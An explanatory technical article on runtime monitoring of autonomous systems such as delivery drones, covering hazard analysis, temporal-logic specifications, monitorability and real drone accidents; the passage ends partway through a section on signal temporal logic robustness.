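# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems in service: checking intended behaviour in unknown contexts

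## What a runtime monitor does and why unfamiliar contexts call for one

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that observes another system while it runs and checks its behaviour against a stated condition. Engineers use monitors in aircraft, cars, trains and robots, during development and in service. The research field, runtime verification, belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes and checks software mathematically. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues warn that researchers disagree on whether "runtime monitoring" and "runtime verification" mean the same thing. Schirmer (2025) treats them as synonyms in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*.

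An autonomous system receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, most definitions agree that such a system makes independent decisions in pursuit of goals, needs little human intervention, and operates in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The surroundings matter most here. A robot in an assembly plant may work all day without help, but the paper calls it automated rather than autonomous because its owners control the plant so tightly that they can predict everything the robot will do.

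Take a delivery drone. In the typical design that Schirmer describes, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit supply position and orientation, a planning algorithm computes a route, and a controller turns the route into motor commands. Engineers can prove useful facts about these classical parts, for instance that the controller is stable. But the drone must also recognise obstacles and find a safe spot near a doorstep. For that, developers turn to machine learning, which offers few formal guarantees or none. Suppose the operator wants two rules to hold on every flight:

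- **Climb rule:** when the flight computer commands a climb, altitude must rise within three seconds.
- **Area rule:** the drone must stay inside its permitted area.

The climb rule concerns the drone's own machinery. The area rule depends on a boundary that somebody else drew, and the boundary may move.

### What testing and proof leave uncovered

Before release, engineers usually gain confidence in a system by testing it or by proving something about it. Testers run the system, or a simulation of it, through scenarios they choose and look for failures. This is comparatively cheap and can be surprisingly effective. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a robot's field test that exposed 33 bugs. Researchers could reproduce all but one in a crude simulation, though by then they knew which situations to simulate. A tester who has never thought of a crane beside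 the flight path will not write a scenario with one, and there are far too many possible scenarios to try them all. Engineers could instead wait for statistics from real use, but if the requirement is fewer than one accident per million hours, Leahy and colleagues point out, collecting enough data means running an unverified system for a long time.

Proof, or formal verification, covers far more ground. Engineers write the requirement as a formula φ, build a mathematical model M of the system and its surroundings, and show that every run of the model satisfies the formula. In Schirmer's notation:

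∀σ ∈ runs(M): σ ⊨ φ

Here σ stands for a single run and ⊨ for "satisfies". One way to establish this is model checking, in which a tool automatically searches every state of the model, but there can be too many states for any computer to search. Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states but requires more skill. Luckcuck describes a project that used it to show that a ground rover would keep its distance from fixed and moving obstacles. The software completed 85% of the proof steps by itself.

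M. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a model made at design time and the world in which the system later operates. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* that a system proved correct may still fail when conditions depart from the design assumptions. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the new conditions.

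An accident in Tolleson, Arizona, shows how quickly a sound check of the area can go out of date. At about 06:58 on 1 October 2025, an Amazon ground crew scanned the area from the rooftops and found nothing that would interrupt normal drone flights. Within about an hour, between 07:30 and 08:00, a crane operator raised a mobile crane about a mile and a quarter from the departure point. At 09:49 a delivery drone flew into the boom, and a second drone hit the same crane while the operator was still assessing the first strike. These times come from the investigators' early findings, reported in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Drones still hit obstacles. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports a federal investigation into a November collision with power lines and a garage in suburban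 Detroit.

Monitoring establishes less than proof does, because it checks only whether the current run satisfies the property φ. It needs no model of the surroundings. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that execution traces are enough, which suits autonomous systems whose inner workings are opaque. However, finding no fault in one flight does not guarantee anything about the next, and how much a long series of such flights can certify is a harder question.

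Monitoring can also continue checking a system after proof stops, because both can use the same specification. Luckcuck compares this to a driving licence. Engineers could formalise the skills required in a driving test and verify before release that a driverless car's software never chooses to break those requirements. They could then monitor the car in traffic against the same requirements and withdraw its "licence" if it stopped complying, whether because of a software fault or because the roads no longer matched its internal model.

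### From trace to verdict

A trace is the time-ordered record of values observed in one run. A property is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates; Bartocci and colleagues define it equivalently as the set of traces that comply. A specification expresses properties in a formal language. Writing one shows how much ordinary English leaves open, such as how far the altitude must rise to count as rising, or what should happen if a second climb command arrives before the three seconds are up.

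The monitor reads the trace and returns a verdict. Havelund, who has worked on runtime verification at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a monitor as a function from finite sequences of events to some set of results. The results could be "satisfied" and "violated", but a monitor that works during the run usually needs a third, "not yet decided", because the run is still going on. Suppose a drone's trace contains these four samples:

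| Time | Climb command | Altitude | Inside area | Climb rule (this command) | Area rule (whole flight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | yes | 40.0 m | yes | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 11 s | no | 40.0 m | yes | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 12 s | no | 39.9 m | yes | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 13 s | no | 39.9 m | yes | violated | not yet decided |

At 12 seconds the drone has not yet climbed, but it has one second left to do so. At 13 seconds the time is up, and no later value can reverse the verdict. A single sample outside the boundary would violate the area rule at once, but the monitor can confirm that the drone complied throughout only when the flight ends. For some properties, no finite trace is enough to reach a final verdict.

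A verdict may also include a margin, such as the distance left to the boundary. Schirmer, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), extended a specification for geofencing, which enforces a virtual boundary around a flight area, so that the monitor computes the time remaining before a possible breach. This is much more useful than an alert after the drone has crossed the boundary.

The monitor is part of a loop. Sensors measure the physical world, computing units choose an action, and actuators such as motors carry it out, which changes what the sensors measure next. Instrumentation, meaning the taps, software hooks or bus listeners attached to this loop, carries selected signals to the monitor. For the two drone rules, these are the climb command, altitude, position and time. Schirmer recommends the smallest set of signals the specification requires, ideally ones already sent over a shared data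 bus, which the monitor can read without changes to the drone. The verdict then goes back into the system, where it may move an actuator directly to a preset position or go to a computing unit that selects the response.

A monitor can check only the signals it receives. Amazon once paused its drone flights over concerns that dust was interfering with the altitude sensors. The company discovered the problem only after flying in the Arizona desert, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A monitor that used the same sensors to check a climb rule would have judged the faulty altitude reading instead of the real altitude. An unfamiliar context can therefore cause errors in the monitor as well as in the system.

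### During the run or afterwards, detecting or preventing

In offline monitoring, the system records its trace in a log, and the monitor analyses the log after the run ends. The analysis can therefore be slow, pass over the trace repeatedly and read it backwards. Schirmer used such an analysis to work out which part of a drone's landing on a ship's deck had violated the specification, and what minimal change to the trace would have satisfied it. This is valuable to a developer but comes too late to help the drone during that landing.

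Online monitoring takes place while the system runs. The monitor must process values in the order they arrive, within the memory and computing time available on board, and without access to later values. Designers choose how closely it keeps pace with the system. In the synchronous arrangement that Bartocci and colleagues describe, the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it. In the asynchronous one, the system continues without waiting, which slows it less but can delay detection.

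Even a prompt verdict of "violated" only records that something has gone wrong. Runtime enforcement adds a component, called an enforcer, between the controller and the machinery to alter commands before they can cause a violation. In an adaptive cruise control example from Sarwar and colleagues, a car starts 95 metres behind another vehicle and must always stay more than 10 metres away. The vehicle ahead drives at a steady 50 km/h, while the following car's faulty controller keeps commanding acceleration. Without an enforcer, the car ends up closer than 10 metres.

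The enforcer permits acceleration only while the gap exceeds 100 metres. It delays the first command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown enough. At 5.22 seconds the gap has shrunk to 100 metres again and the controller has issued no command, so the enforcer inserts one to hold speed. It blocks another command to accelerate at 9.0 seconds and inserts one to decelerate at about 10.67 seconds. The car never comes within 10 metres of the one in front.

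To intervene in time, the enforcer has to predict where the car is heading. It uses equations of motion and, in this example, assumes that the leading car keeps a constant speed. Plain monitoring avoids depending on a model, but prevention brings back some of that dependence. A designer who expects unfamiliar contexts has to weigh the benefit of intervening earlier against the chance that the prediction is wrong.

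### From Java programs to flight tests

Research on monitoring is older than its present name. Havelund dates his interest to around 2000. He and a colleague had been working on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and were exploring methods between full verification and testing that scales to large programs. Their first monitoring system, Java PathExplorer, inserted code into compiled Java programs to make them send events to a separate monitor. The monitor checked the events against formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, and looked for signs of deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. A workshop on runtime verification followed in 2001 and became an annual conference in 2010.

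Researchers then extended these methods from programs to machines. Between 2006 and 2010, Havelund took part in a project to command and monitor NASA's rocket launch platforms, with measurements arriving from equipment across the site. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a tool that generates monitors for an autonomous rover. In aviation, Schirmer describes NASA's Safeguard, an independent unit that can end a drone's flight when it breaks geographical limits, and a DLR flight test, published in 2020, in which a monitor ran on a reconfigurable chip aboard an unmanned aircraft. Monitoring in everyday practice is often simpler. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) asked 34 respondents how they monitor autonomous systems at run time. They most often chose checks on the values and ranges of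 variables (29%), followed by monitoring of requirements (21%), which is closer to what researchers mean by runtime monitoring.

### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to uncertainty and context. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and includes "unknown unknowns", features of the world that designers neither anticipate nor understand. It arises when operators use a system outside its intended setting, when the setting changes over time (as with the crane at Tolleson), or when the system changes its surroundings. Designers cannot model what they do not know, so they rely on expectations instead.

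Context includes everything outside the system that bears on whether its behaviour is right, such as its physical surroundings, other agents, and the legal, ethical and social rules in force. Engineers used to deal with such rules at design time, but once a system makes its own decisions, compliance depends on what it decides in service. Leahy and colleagues want the rules turned into requirements on behaviour that engineers can verify. This is easy for a flight restriction, which translates readily into coordinates, but harder for an instruction to behave reasonably near a playground.

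A system's design conditions are the contexts for which engineers built and verified it. For road vehicles, these are usually called the operational design domain. Tests and proofs are no longer reliable evidence outside these conditions, but a monitor still checks the actual run, though only against the properties that someone specified. According to the published flight data, the first Tolleson drone was flying almost level at about its planned height when it reached the crane. If its route lay inside the permitted area, a monitor with only the climb and area rules would have raised no alarm.

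Monitors can identify that a system no longer meets its requirements, Leahy and colleagues write, but "they cannot decide what to do about it". In their example, a car's brakes slow it less sharply than they should. The monitor can detect the loss, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier in future, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. The drone that failed to climb at 13 seconds poses the same difficulty. It may have a failing motor, an overweight parcel or dust in a sensor. Landing immediately could be right if the motor is failing but needlessly risky if the sensor is dusty, particularly above a busy road.

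## Choosing which properties to check

A monitor cannot directly check that a delivery drone will "behave as intended", because no signal on board corresponds to that instruction. Engineers must first turn it into conditions on values in the trace, such as altitude, position and commands. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers often choose these conditions by judgement alone, or monitor whatever data are available. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, gives them a better starting point.

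### Deriving a property from a hazard

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones on a test flight in Oregon shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up and crashed. Their software had wrongly registered a landing, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, attributed the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update (record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*).

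Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, leads to a property that this shutdown would have violated. Older kinds of hazard analysis start from parts that fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but a command is wrong for the situation. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps, which look like this for the drone:

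1. The operator and others with a stake in the flights name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to people on the ground. They then list hazards, meaning states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. A drone in the air without enough lift is a hazard. It may fall on an empty field, but it may also fall on a pavement. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the drone must keep enough lift whenever it is airborne.
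2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which part commands which and what feedback returns. Here the flight computer commands the motors, and sensors report the altitude.
3. For each command, the analysts look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Commanding the motors off is right after landing and dangerous in the air, so the flight computer must never do it in the air.
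4. The analysts ask why the controller might do it anyway. One answer is that a false altitude reading makes the flight computer treat the drone as landed.

The fourth step determines which signals the monitor needs. If the monitor relied on the same altitude reading as the flight computer, it would accept the false landing too. Earlier Amazon drones carried "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, but Bloomberg reported that the company had removed them. Amazon later said it had combined several sensor inputs so that one errant reading from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, could not cause an accident, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A property that a monitor could use is therefore:

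- **Motor rule:** when the flight computer commands the motors off, two independent sensors must show that the drone is on the ground.

The rule is not specific to lidar or software updates, so it can cover causes that nobody predicted. Bloomberg also blamed rain for the Oregon crashes, but Flying reports that there was none in the area that day, and the rule would apply either way. In 2019 an Aurora aircraft on a test flight vibrated more than engineers had measured when they set the threshold for sensing the ground. The NTSB found that its autopilot switched to "ground" mode in the air and slowed the rotors. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold, causing the computer to register a touchdown and disable the thrusters during the descent. A rule against cutting lift in the air covers all of these cases, provided the monitor has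 a sensor that the vibration or the faulty update does not affect.

### Five levels of property

Analysing one command yields only a few rules. To see where a list has gaps, engineers can sort it by how much of the system each rule covers. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish five levels for aircraft:

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
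|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element, such as a sensor | The lidar produces a value every second |
| System | A function that combines several items | Acceleration summed over one second matches the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems together | After a command to climb, altitude rises within three seconds |
| Mission | Whether the aircraft is carrying out its task and still can | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then its destination |
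| Operation | The limits that apply to every mission | When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |

The lower three levels follow established guidance for civil aircraft. The upper two matter more for autonomous aircraft, which may change their plans during a flight, so somebody has to define which plans are acceptable. An operation can also be safe even if the aircraft is not. In an example from Schirmer and colleagues, a drone that falls to the ground once every thousand hours is an unsafe aircraft, but flying it only over unpopulated land may be a safe operation. The climb and motor rules belong to the aircraft level and the area rule to the operation level.

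Schirmer notes that engineers usually attach monitors to individual parts, which makes it hard to judge the state of the whole. A lidar that delivers a wrong altitude on time every second satisfies the item-level rule in the table, but a system-level comparison with a second sensor could expose the error. A working drone can satisfy every rule at the lower three levels while it flies into closed airspace. An operator who monitored only the permitted area would get no warning of a failing motor, because a drone that drops straight down is still inside the area.

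Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, tested this kind of gap in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. When the braking controller acts, it sends a status signal that tells the speed controller to release the throttle. They corrupted that signal, and the car braked and accelerated at the same time. The distance to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the mismatch between deceleration and status signal well before that. The speed controller's monitor detected nothing wrong because the controller was responding correctly to the status it received, and the network monitor detected nothing because the messages were arriving normally.

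In a second simulation, the researchers flooded the car's internal network with messages and delayed the distance data going to the braking controller. This time both the network monitor and the braking controller's monitor raised an alarm, the network monitor much earlier. These results are encouraging, but the researchers injected faults they had identified in their own analysis, so the results don't show how the monitors would perform on a fault missing from that analysis.

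Covering every level also produces long lists of requirements. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can yield up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations, and that engineers lack a framework for prioritising them. STPA does give some help with priorities, because analysts trace each dangerous command to hazards and each hazard to losses. They can therefore use limited on-board computing time to check the rules that protect lives, and check rules about customer satisfaction afterwards from a log.

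### Outcomes and methods

The area rule concerns an outcome, so the drone may take any route that stays inside the area. Other rules prescribe a method. For example, a rule from Schirmer and colleagues limits an aircraft's deviation from its path to ten metres over the last 30 seconds.

The path rule can mislead in contexts the designers did not foresee. A drone that swerves 15 metres to avoid a crane breaks the rule, while one that stays on course and hits the crane complies with it until impact. A planned path is the designers' solution for arriving safely, and it's only as good as their knowledge of the surroundings. The things people want to protect change much less from place to place. Leveson and Thomas likewise advise against writing a particular solution into a safety constraint, because engineers may then overlook a better one.

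Outcome rules also suit systems that make their own decisions. Schirmer wants specifications to act as a "sandbox", strict enough for safety but loose enough for the system to react on its own. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a swarm in which each drone must stay within a safety envelope, however the software plans the mission.

Still, engineers have to pick the right outcome to check. The area rule would not have covered the crane at Tolleson. A rule that the drone must keep a safe distance from all obstacles would cover the crane and the power lines in the Detroit accident that Betz reported. But checking that rule requires a sensor that can detect a thin cable, whereas checking the path rule requires only the drone's position and the plan.

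Method rules often give earlier warning. Suppose the planned path runs parallel to the boundary of the permitted area, 40 metres inside it, and a fault makes the drone drift towards the boundary at 5 metres per second. The drone breaks the ten-metre path rule after 2 seconds but the area rule only after 8 seconds.

A margin recovers part of the difference. If the drone can brake at a = 2.5 m/s² from a speed of v = 5 m/s, its stopping distance is

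v² / 2a = 25 / 5 = 5 metres

A stricter area rule could require the drone to stay at least this far from the boundary. The drone would break this rule after 7 seconds, the last moment at which it could still stop inside the area. In practice, engineers would add more room for delays.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, apply the same idea to two aircraft in formation. A wingman in state x may satisfy the plain constraint φ(x) ≥ 0 because it is still at the permitted distance from the leader, but be closing too fast to avoid a collision. They therefore use a stricter constraint, h(x) ≥ 0, which holds only if some available command can keep the aircraft safe from then on.

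*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of this approach on an F-16 jet. In one test, the pilot flew towards a geofence as instructed, while the software tracked a normalised time to collision with it. About 100 seconds in, the software gradually took control and turned the jet parallel to the boundary. It returned control at about 150 seconds, after the pilot had decided to fly away. The software needed information about how the jet moves, but not about the pilot's reasons. Likewise, the margin a drone needs depends on how it moves, so 5 metres would be too short with a heavy parcel or a tailwind.

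Engineers can also use both kinds of rule, with a different response for each. The monitor might alert an operator when the aircraft leaves the path, but trigger an emergency landing only when the aircraft is at risk of crossing the boundary.

### Who states the intended behaviour

In STPA, people such as managers, regulators or customers decide which losses count. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) proposes a similar division of roles for AI systems in general. People write down their expectations as prescriptions, separately from the AI system, and a monitor checks outputs only against those prescriptions and flags any that do not meet them.

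Onnes gives the example of a system that recommends treatments and is trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital may follow its own protocol, so a recommendation that is accurate in general can be wrong there. Onnes defines intended behaviour as output that is accurate according to the AI system and adheres to the prescriptions.

Onnes considers it ineffective to learn the intended behaviour from data instead, as banks do when they detect credit card fraud by comparing purchases with normal ones, because this would produce a second model similar to the one being monitored. A written prescription adds information that the training data may lack, and it should be easier to change. If an authority closes part of the airspace, the drone's operator can redraw the permitted area in the monitor without retraining any software. However, Onnes presents a conceptual framework rather than a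 working monitor, and it depends on people being able to say what they expect.

### Vague, context-dependent and missing requirements

People often can't specify exactly what behaviour they intend. A bank may want its loan system to be fair, but Onnes points out that it is unclear what fairness would entail. Norms and protocols can help, since they specify what people should do and to whom the rule applies, but Onnes regards them as only a partial representation of intended behaviour.

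It may be easier to agree on what would be unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking the ethics of AI systems, applies STPA and includes loss of fairness or reputation among the possible losses. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe a hazard by naming the actual condition, such as an aircraft being too close to another, instead of using the word "unsafe". For the bank, that condition might be that two applicants with the same finances receive different decisions. Naming the condition makes the requirement testable, but someone who thinks fairness requires equal approval rates across neighbourhoods would write a different rule, and the bank would have to choose.

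Other requirements are clear enough but depend on the situation. Gautham and colleagues note that braking at a given moment may prevent a collision on a dry road but come too late on snow. STPA handles this by making the context part of the rule, as with "in the air" in the drone example. Some dangers grow gradually. In the formation flights that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a wingman may pass quickly through the leader's jet wash without trouble, but staying there can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. They put such conditions in a separate class of "soft" safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. One calls for the wingman to stay 50 feet away from the path the leader flew in the previous 60 seconds, though they admit this oversimplifies jet wash. Their plan leaves the soft constraints to a human safety pilot, while software enforces the geofence and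 the minimum separation.

Rules that nobody thought to write are a harder problem. According to *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), system failures often come from the difficulty of specifying all requirements correctly and completely rather than from programming errors. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but this applies only to the types, and an analyst still has to imagine the contexts in which a command would be dangerous.

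Hawkins and Ryan Conmy look for missing rules by going through the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to put into service. They ask what could prove each claim in it wrong during operation, and use the answers to decide what to monitor. For the claim that a self-driving car detects pedestrians reliably enough, the operator counts missed pedestrians across the fleet and investigates if the rate per 1,000 miles exceeds the rate in testing by 10%. In their example, the cars did comfortably better in testing than required, so this threshold gives a warning before the fleet breaches the requirement. Finding an unapproved version of the detection software also triggers an investigation, because the earlier evidence may not apply to that version.

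This is more systematic than relying on judgement, but analysts still consider only events they can foresee. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore recommend periodic reviews to find additional monitors. They also include a trigger for camera images outside the range covered in testing. This trigger could respond to a scene nobody had described in advance, but engineers would still have to work out whether the scene was dangerous and what the car should have done.

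## Writing properties that a monitor can decide

The climb, area and motor rules are still English sentences. Before a program can check one, somebody has to define its words in terms of the trace. Schirmer uses "rise" to mean that three consecutive altimeter readings increase, which fits the climb rule well. The proposition *rising* is true at a sample if the current reading is higher than the previous one, and the previous one is higher than the one before it. The rest of the rule concerns time, which temporal logic can express.

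### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) of ordinary logic:

- **G p**, "always p": p is true at this sample and at every later one.
- **F p**, "eventually p": p is true at this sample or at some later one.
- **p U q**, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every sample before that.

The area rule becomes G inside. Operators can also be combined. If a drone must fly to waypoint A, then to B and then to its destination D, Schirmer's formula has this form:

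(¬atB U atA) ∧ (¬atD U atB) ∧ F atD

The drone must not be at B until it has been at A, must not be at D until it has been at B, and must eventually reach D.

This language is called linear temporal logic (LTL). Its operators constrain the order of observations but not the time between them, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. A drone that waited an hour before climbing would satisfy "climb → F rising". Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) therefore attaches an interval to each operator, so that F[a,b] p means that p is true at some sample between a and b steps from now. At 10 samples a second, three seconds are 30 steps, and the climb rule for one command becomes:

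climb → F[0,30] rising

For the whole flight, the rule is G (climb → F[0,30] rising). Here are two flights in which the command comes at step 0 and the altitude stays at 40.0 metres until step 27:

| Step | Flight 1: altitude | Rising | Verdict | Flight 2: altitude | Rising | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 40.0 m | no | not yet decided | 40.0 m | no | not yet decided |
| 28 | 40.1 m | no | not yet decided | 40.0 m | no | not yet decided |
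| 29 | 40.2 m | yes | satisfied | 40.0 m | no | not yet decided |
| 30 | 40.3 m | yes | satisfied | 40.1 m | no | violated |
| 31 | 40.4 m | yes | satisfied | 40.2 m | yes | violated |

The second drone had gained height by step 30, exactly three seconds after the command, but *rising* requires two increases in a row, so it became true one step too late. In effect, the formula requires a higher reading within 2.9 seconds. Changing the interval to [0,31] would allow the full three seconds.

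The start of the interval also matters, because a drone that was already rising when the command arrived satisfies the formula at once, even if it then levels off. Starting the interval at 2 would exclude readings from before the command. The interval's bounds also have no unit, a feature of MLTL that *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) points out. If an engineer doubled the sampling rate without changing the formula, the drone would have only 1.5 seconds to climb.

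Finite intervals limit the wait for a verdict. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) calls the number of steps needed for a verdict the formula's horizon. The horizon for one climb command is 30 steps. If the drone also had to keep rising for one second, the formula would be climb → F[0,30] G[0,10] rising, and the horizon would grow to 40 steps.

### When a verdict is final

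Suppose the log of a flight ends at step 20, before the drone has started to rise. Under the definition in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (Wang, Kosaian and Rozier, 2025), F[0,30] *rising* is false on this trace, because *rising* is not true in any recorded sample. That may be acceptable for a finished log, but during a flight it would be wrong to report a violation while the drone still has a second left to rise.

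*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) restates two maxims that Bauer and colleagues proposed for such cases. *Impartiality* means that a monitor must not give a final verdict that later samples could overturn, and *anticipation* means that it must give the verdict as soon as no later samples could change it. LTL on finite traces does not meet both maxims for every formula. A monitor with a third verdict, "not yet decided", can meet them because it can wait until all possible continuations of the trace lead to the same verdict.

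Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, sorts the trace so far, or *prefix*, accordingly:

- A **good prefix** satisfies the property however the run continues.
- A **bad prefix** violates it however the run continues.
- An **ugly prefix** is undecided and will remain so, because no continuation ever turns it into a good or bad one.

A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a final verdict always remains possible. In the classical setting that Bollig describes, the monitor assumes nothing about the system, so a final verdict must hold for every conceivable sequence of further observations. This is useful in unfamiliar contexts because, if the signals are accurate, nothing unexpected in the surroundings can make a final verdict wrong.

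For some properties, every prefix is ugly. The formula GF a, "always eventually a", requires a to recur forever. *Towards Partial Monitoring* gives the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear facility and must always eventually inspect tank 1. The monitor can never report that the property is satisfied, because the rover may stop inspecting the tank even after a thousand inspections, and it can never report a violation, because the rover may still return even after a week away.

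Waiting for the end of the run does not help much. On a finite trace, GF a only requires a to be true at the last sample, because no sample follows it. A rover could neglect tank 1 all day and still satisfy the property by finishing its shift there.

A deadline solves the problem. At 10 samples a second, G F[0,6000] inspect requires that an inspection always follow within ten minutes. Once a full window passes without one, the prefix is bad and the monitor can report a violation.

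Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, prove a general rule for metric temporal logic (MTL), a relative of MLTL that also allows intervals without an upper limit. To apply it, write every operator in terms of U: F p is "true U p", and G p is ¬F ¬p. If every U without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every violation. If the number is always even, it can detect every satisfaction. The rover's original rule expands to:

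¬(true U ¬(true U inspect))

The outer U is inside one negation and the inner U inside two, so neither condition holds. The deadline puts a time limit on the inner U, so the rule no longer applies to it. That leaves only the outer U, inside one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. It can't confirm that the rover has complied, because the patrol has no end.

The same reasoning applies to the climb rule. The table below compares it with other formulas, most of which follow patterns that Bollig classifies:

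| Formula | Meaning | Can detect every violation | Can detect every satisfaction | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G inside | The drone always stays in the area | yes | no | yes |
| G (climb → F[0,30] rising) | Every climb command leads to a rise in time | yes | no | yes |
| F landed | The drone lands at some point | no | yes | yes |
| ¬atB U atA | The drone reaches A, and does so before B | no | yes | yes |
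| F landed ∨ G linked | The drone lands at some point or keeps its radio link forever | no | no | yes |
| GF inspect | Inspections never cease | no | no | no |
| FG stable | From some point on, the drone is always stable | no | no | no |

Researchers define "monitorable" in different ways, and the formula F landed ∨ G linked meets one definition but not another. It passes Bollig's test because the drone can always still land, which would satisfy the formula. Amara and colleagues require a monitor to detect every violation or every satisfaction. The formula fails this stricter test. A drone that loses its link and never lands violates the property, but a monitor can never report the violation. The stricter test is more useful for a safety rule, since an operator needs an alarm whenever the rule is broken.

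Even a deadline works only if the monitor keeps track of time. Bollig describes a model in which the monitor changes state only when it reads a new event, and points out that such a monitor cannot infer anything from the absence of events. If the drone's altimeter stopped sending at step 12, a monitor of this kind would need its own timer to reach step 30 and report that the climb was overdue.

Writing a rule in terms of past events can also help. The climb rule could require, at every sample, that a command given 30 steps ago has been followed by a rise. The alarm comes at the same moment as before, but the monitor needs only the samples it has already received. Bollig proves that a timed formula of the form "always ψ" is monitorable whenever ψ refers only to the present and past. The full timed logic in the notes also includes operators about the future, and it is an open question whether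 an algorithm can decide if a given formula in that logic is monitorable.

### What to report when no final verdict is possible

Sometimes engineers can't set a deadline, perhaps because nobody knows how long a task should take in an unfamiliar place. Schirmer describes monitors with four verdicts, which split "not yet decided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Suppose air traffic control must eventually answer every request from a drone. While a request is open, the monitor reports "presumably false". It switches to "presumably true" once every request has been answered, and back when the next request goes out. A provisional verdict is good enough for a light on an operator's console, but a poor reason to land a drone, because the answer might arrive a second later.

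*Towards Partial Monitoring* uses a fourth verdict for a different purpose. Its monitors report "give up" as soon as the prefix is ugly, so that the system can reclaim the memory and computing time they use. The method starts with an ordinary monitor, a state machine in which each state has a verdict. For every undecided state, a program searches for a path to a state marked "satisfied" or "violated". If there is none, it changes the undecided state's verdict to "give up".

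For the rule about tank 1, the result is a monitor that gives up before it has read anything. A longer rule for the same rover shows the method's value. Radiation readings must stay low until one of two things happens:

- The reading is high, and the rover eventually moves to a decontamination zone.
- The reading is medium, and from then on the rover always eventually inspects one of the tanks.

After a high reading, the monitor waits for the move to decontamination and then reports "satisfied". After a medium reading, it stops without a verdict. Any other event during the initial phase is a violation. Two of the three branches therefore produce useful verdicts, although the formula as a whole is not monitorable.

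However, the monitor stops checking just when the rover begins its inspections, which are the purpose of the patrol. For simple cases like the rule about tank 1, *Towards Partial Monitoring* itself recommends rewriting the property. Adding even a generous deadline would give the operator more information than a monitor that has stopped checking.

### Measuring the margin

A drone that clears a boundary by 10 centimetres and one that clears it by 50 metres both satisfy G inside. Signal temporal logic (STL) can tell them apart because its basic propositions are inequalities over numerical signals, such as 2 − d ≥ 0 for "the distance d is at most 2 metres". The value of the left-hand side shows how comfortably the inequality holds. A set of rules extends this value to whole formulas. The result, usually called robustness and written ρ, is the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the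 property. In Schirmer's version, the main rules are:

- For an inequality f ≥ 0, ρ is the current value of f.
- For ¬φ, ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For φ ∨ ψ, ρ is the maximum of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For G[a,b] φ, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ) over steps a to b.
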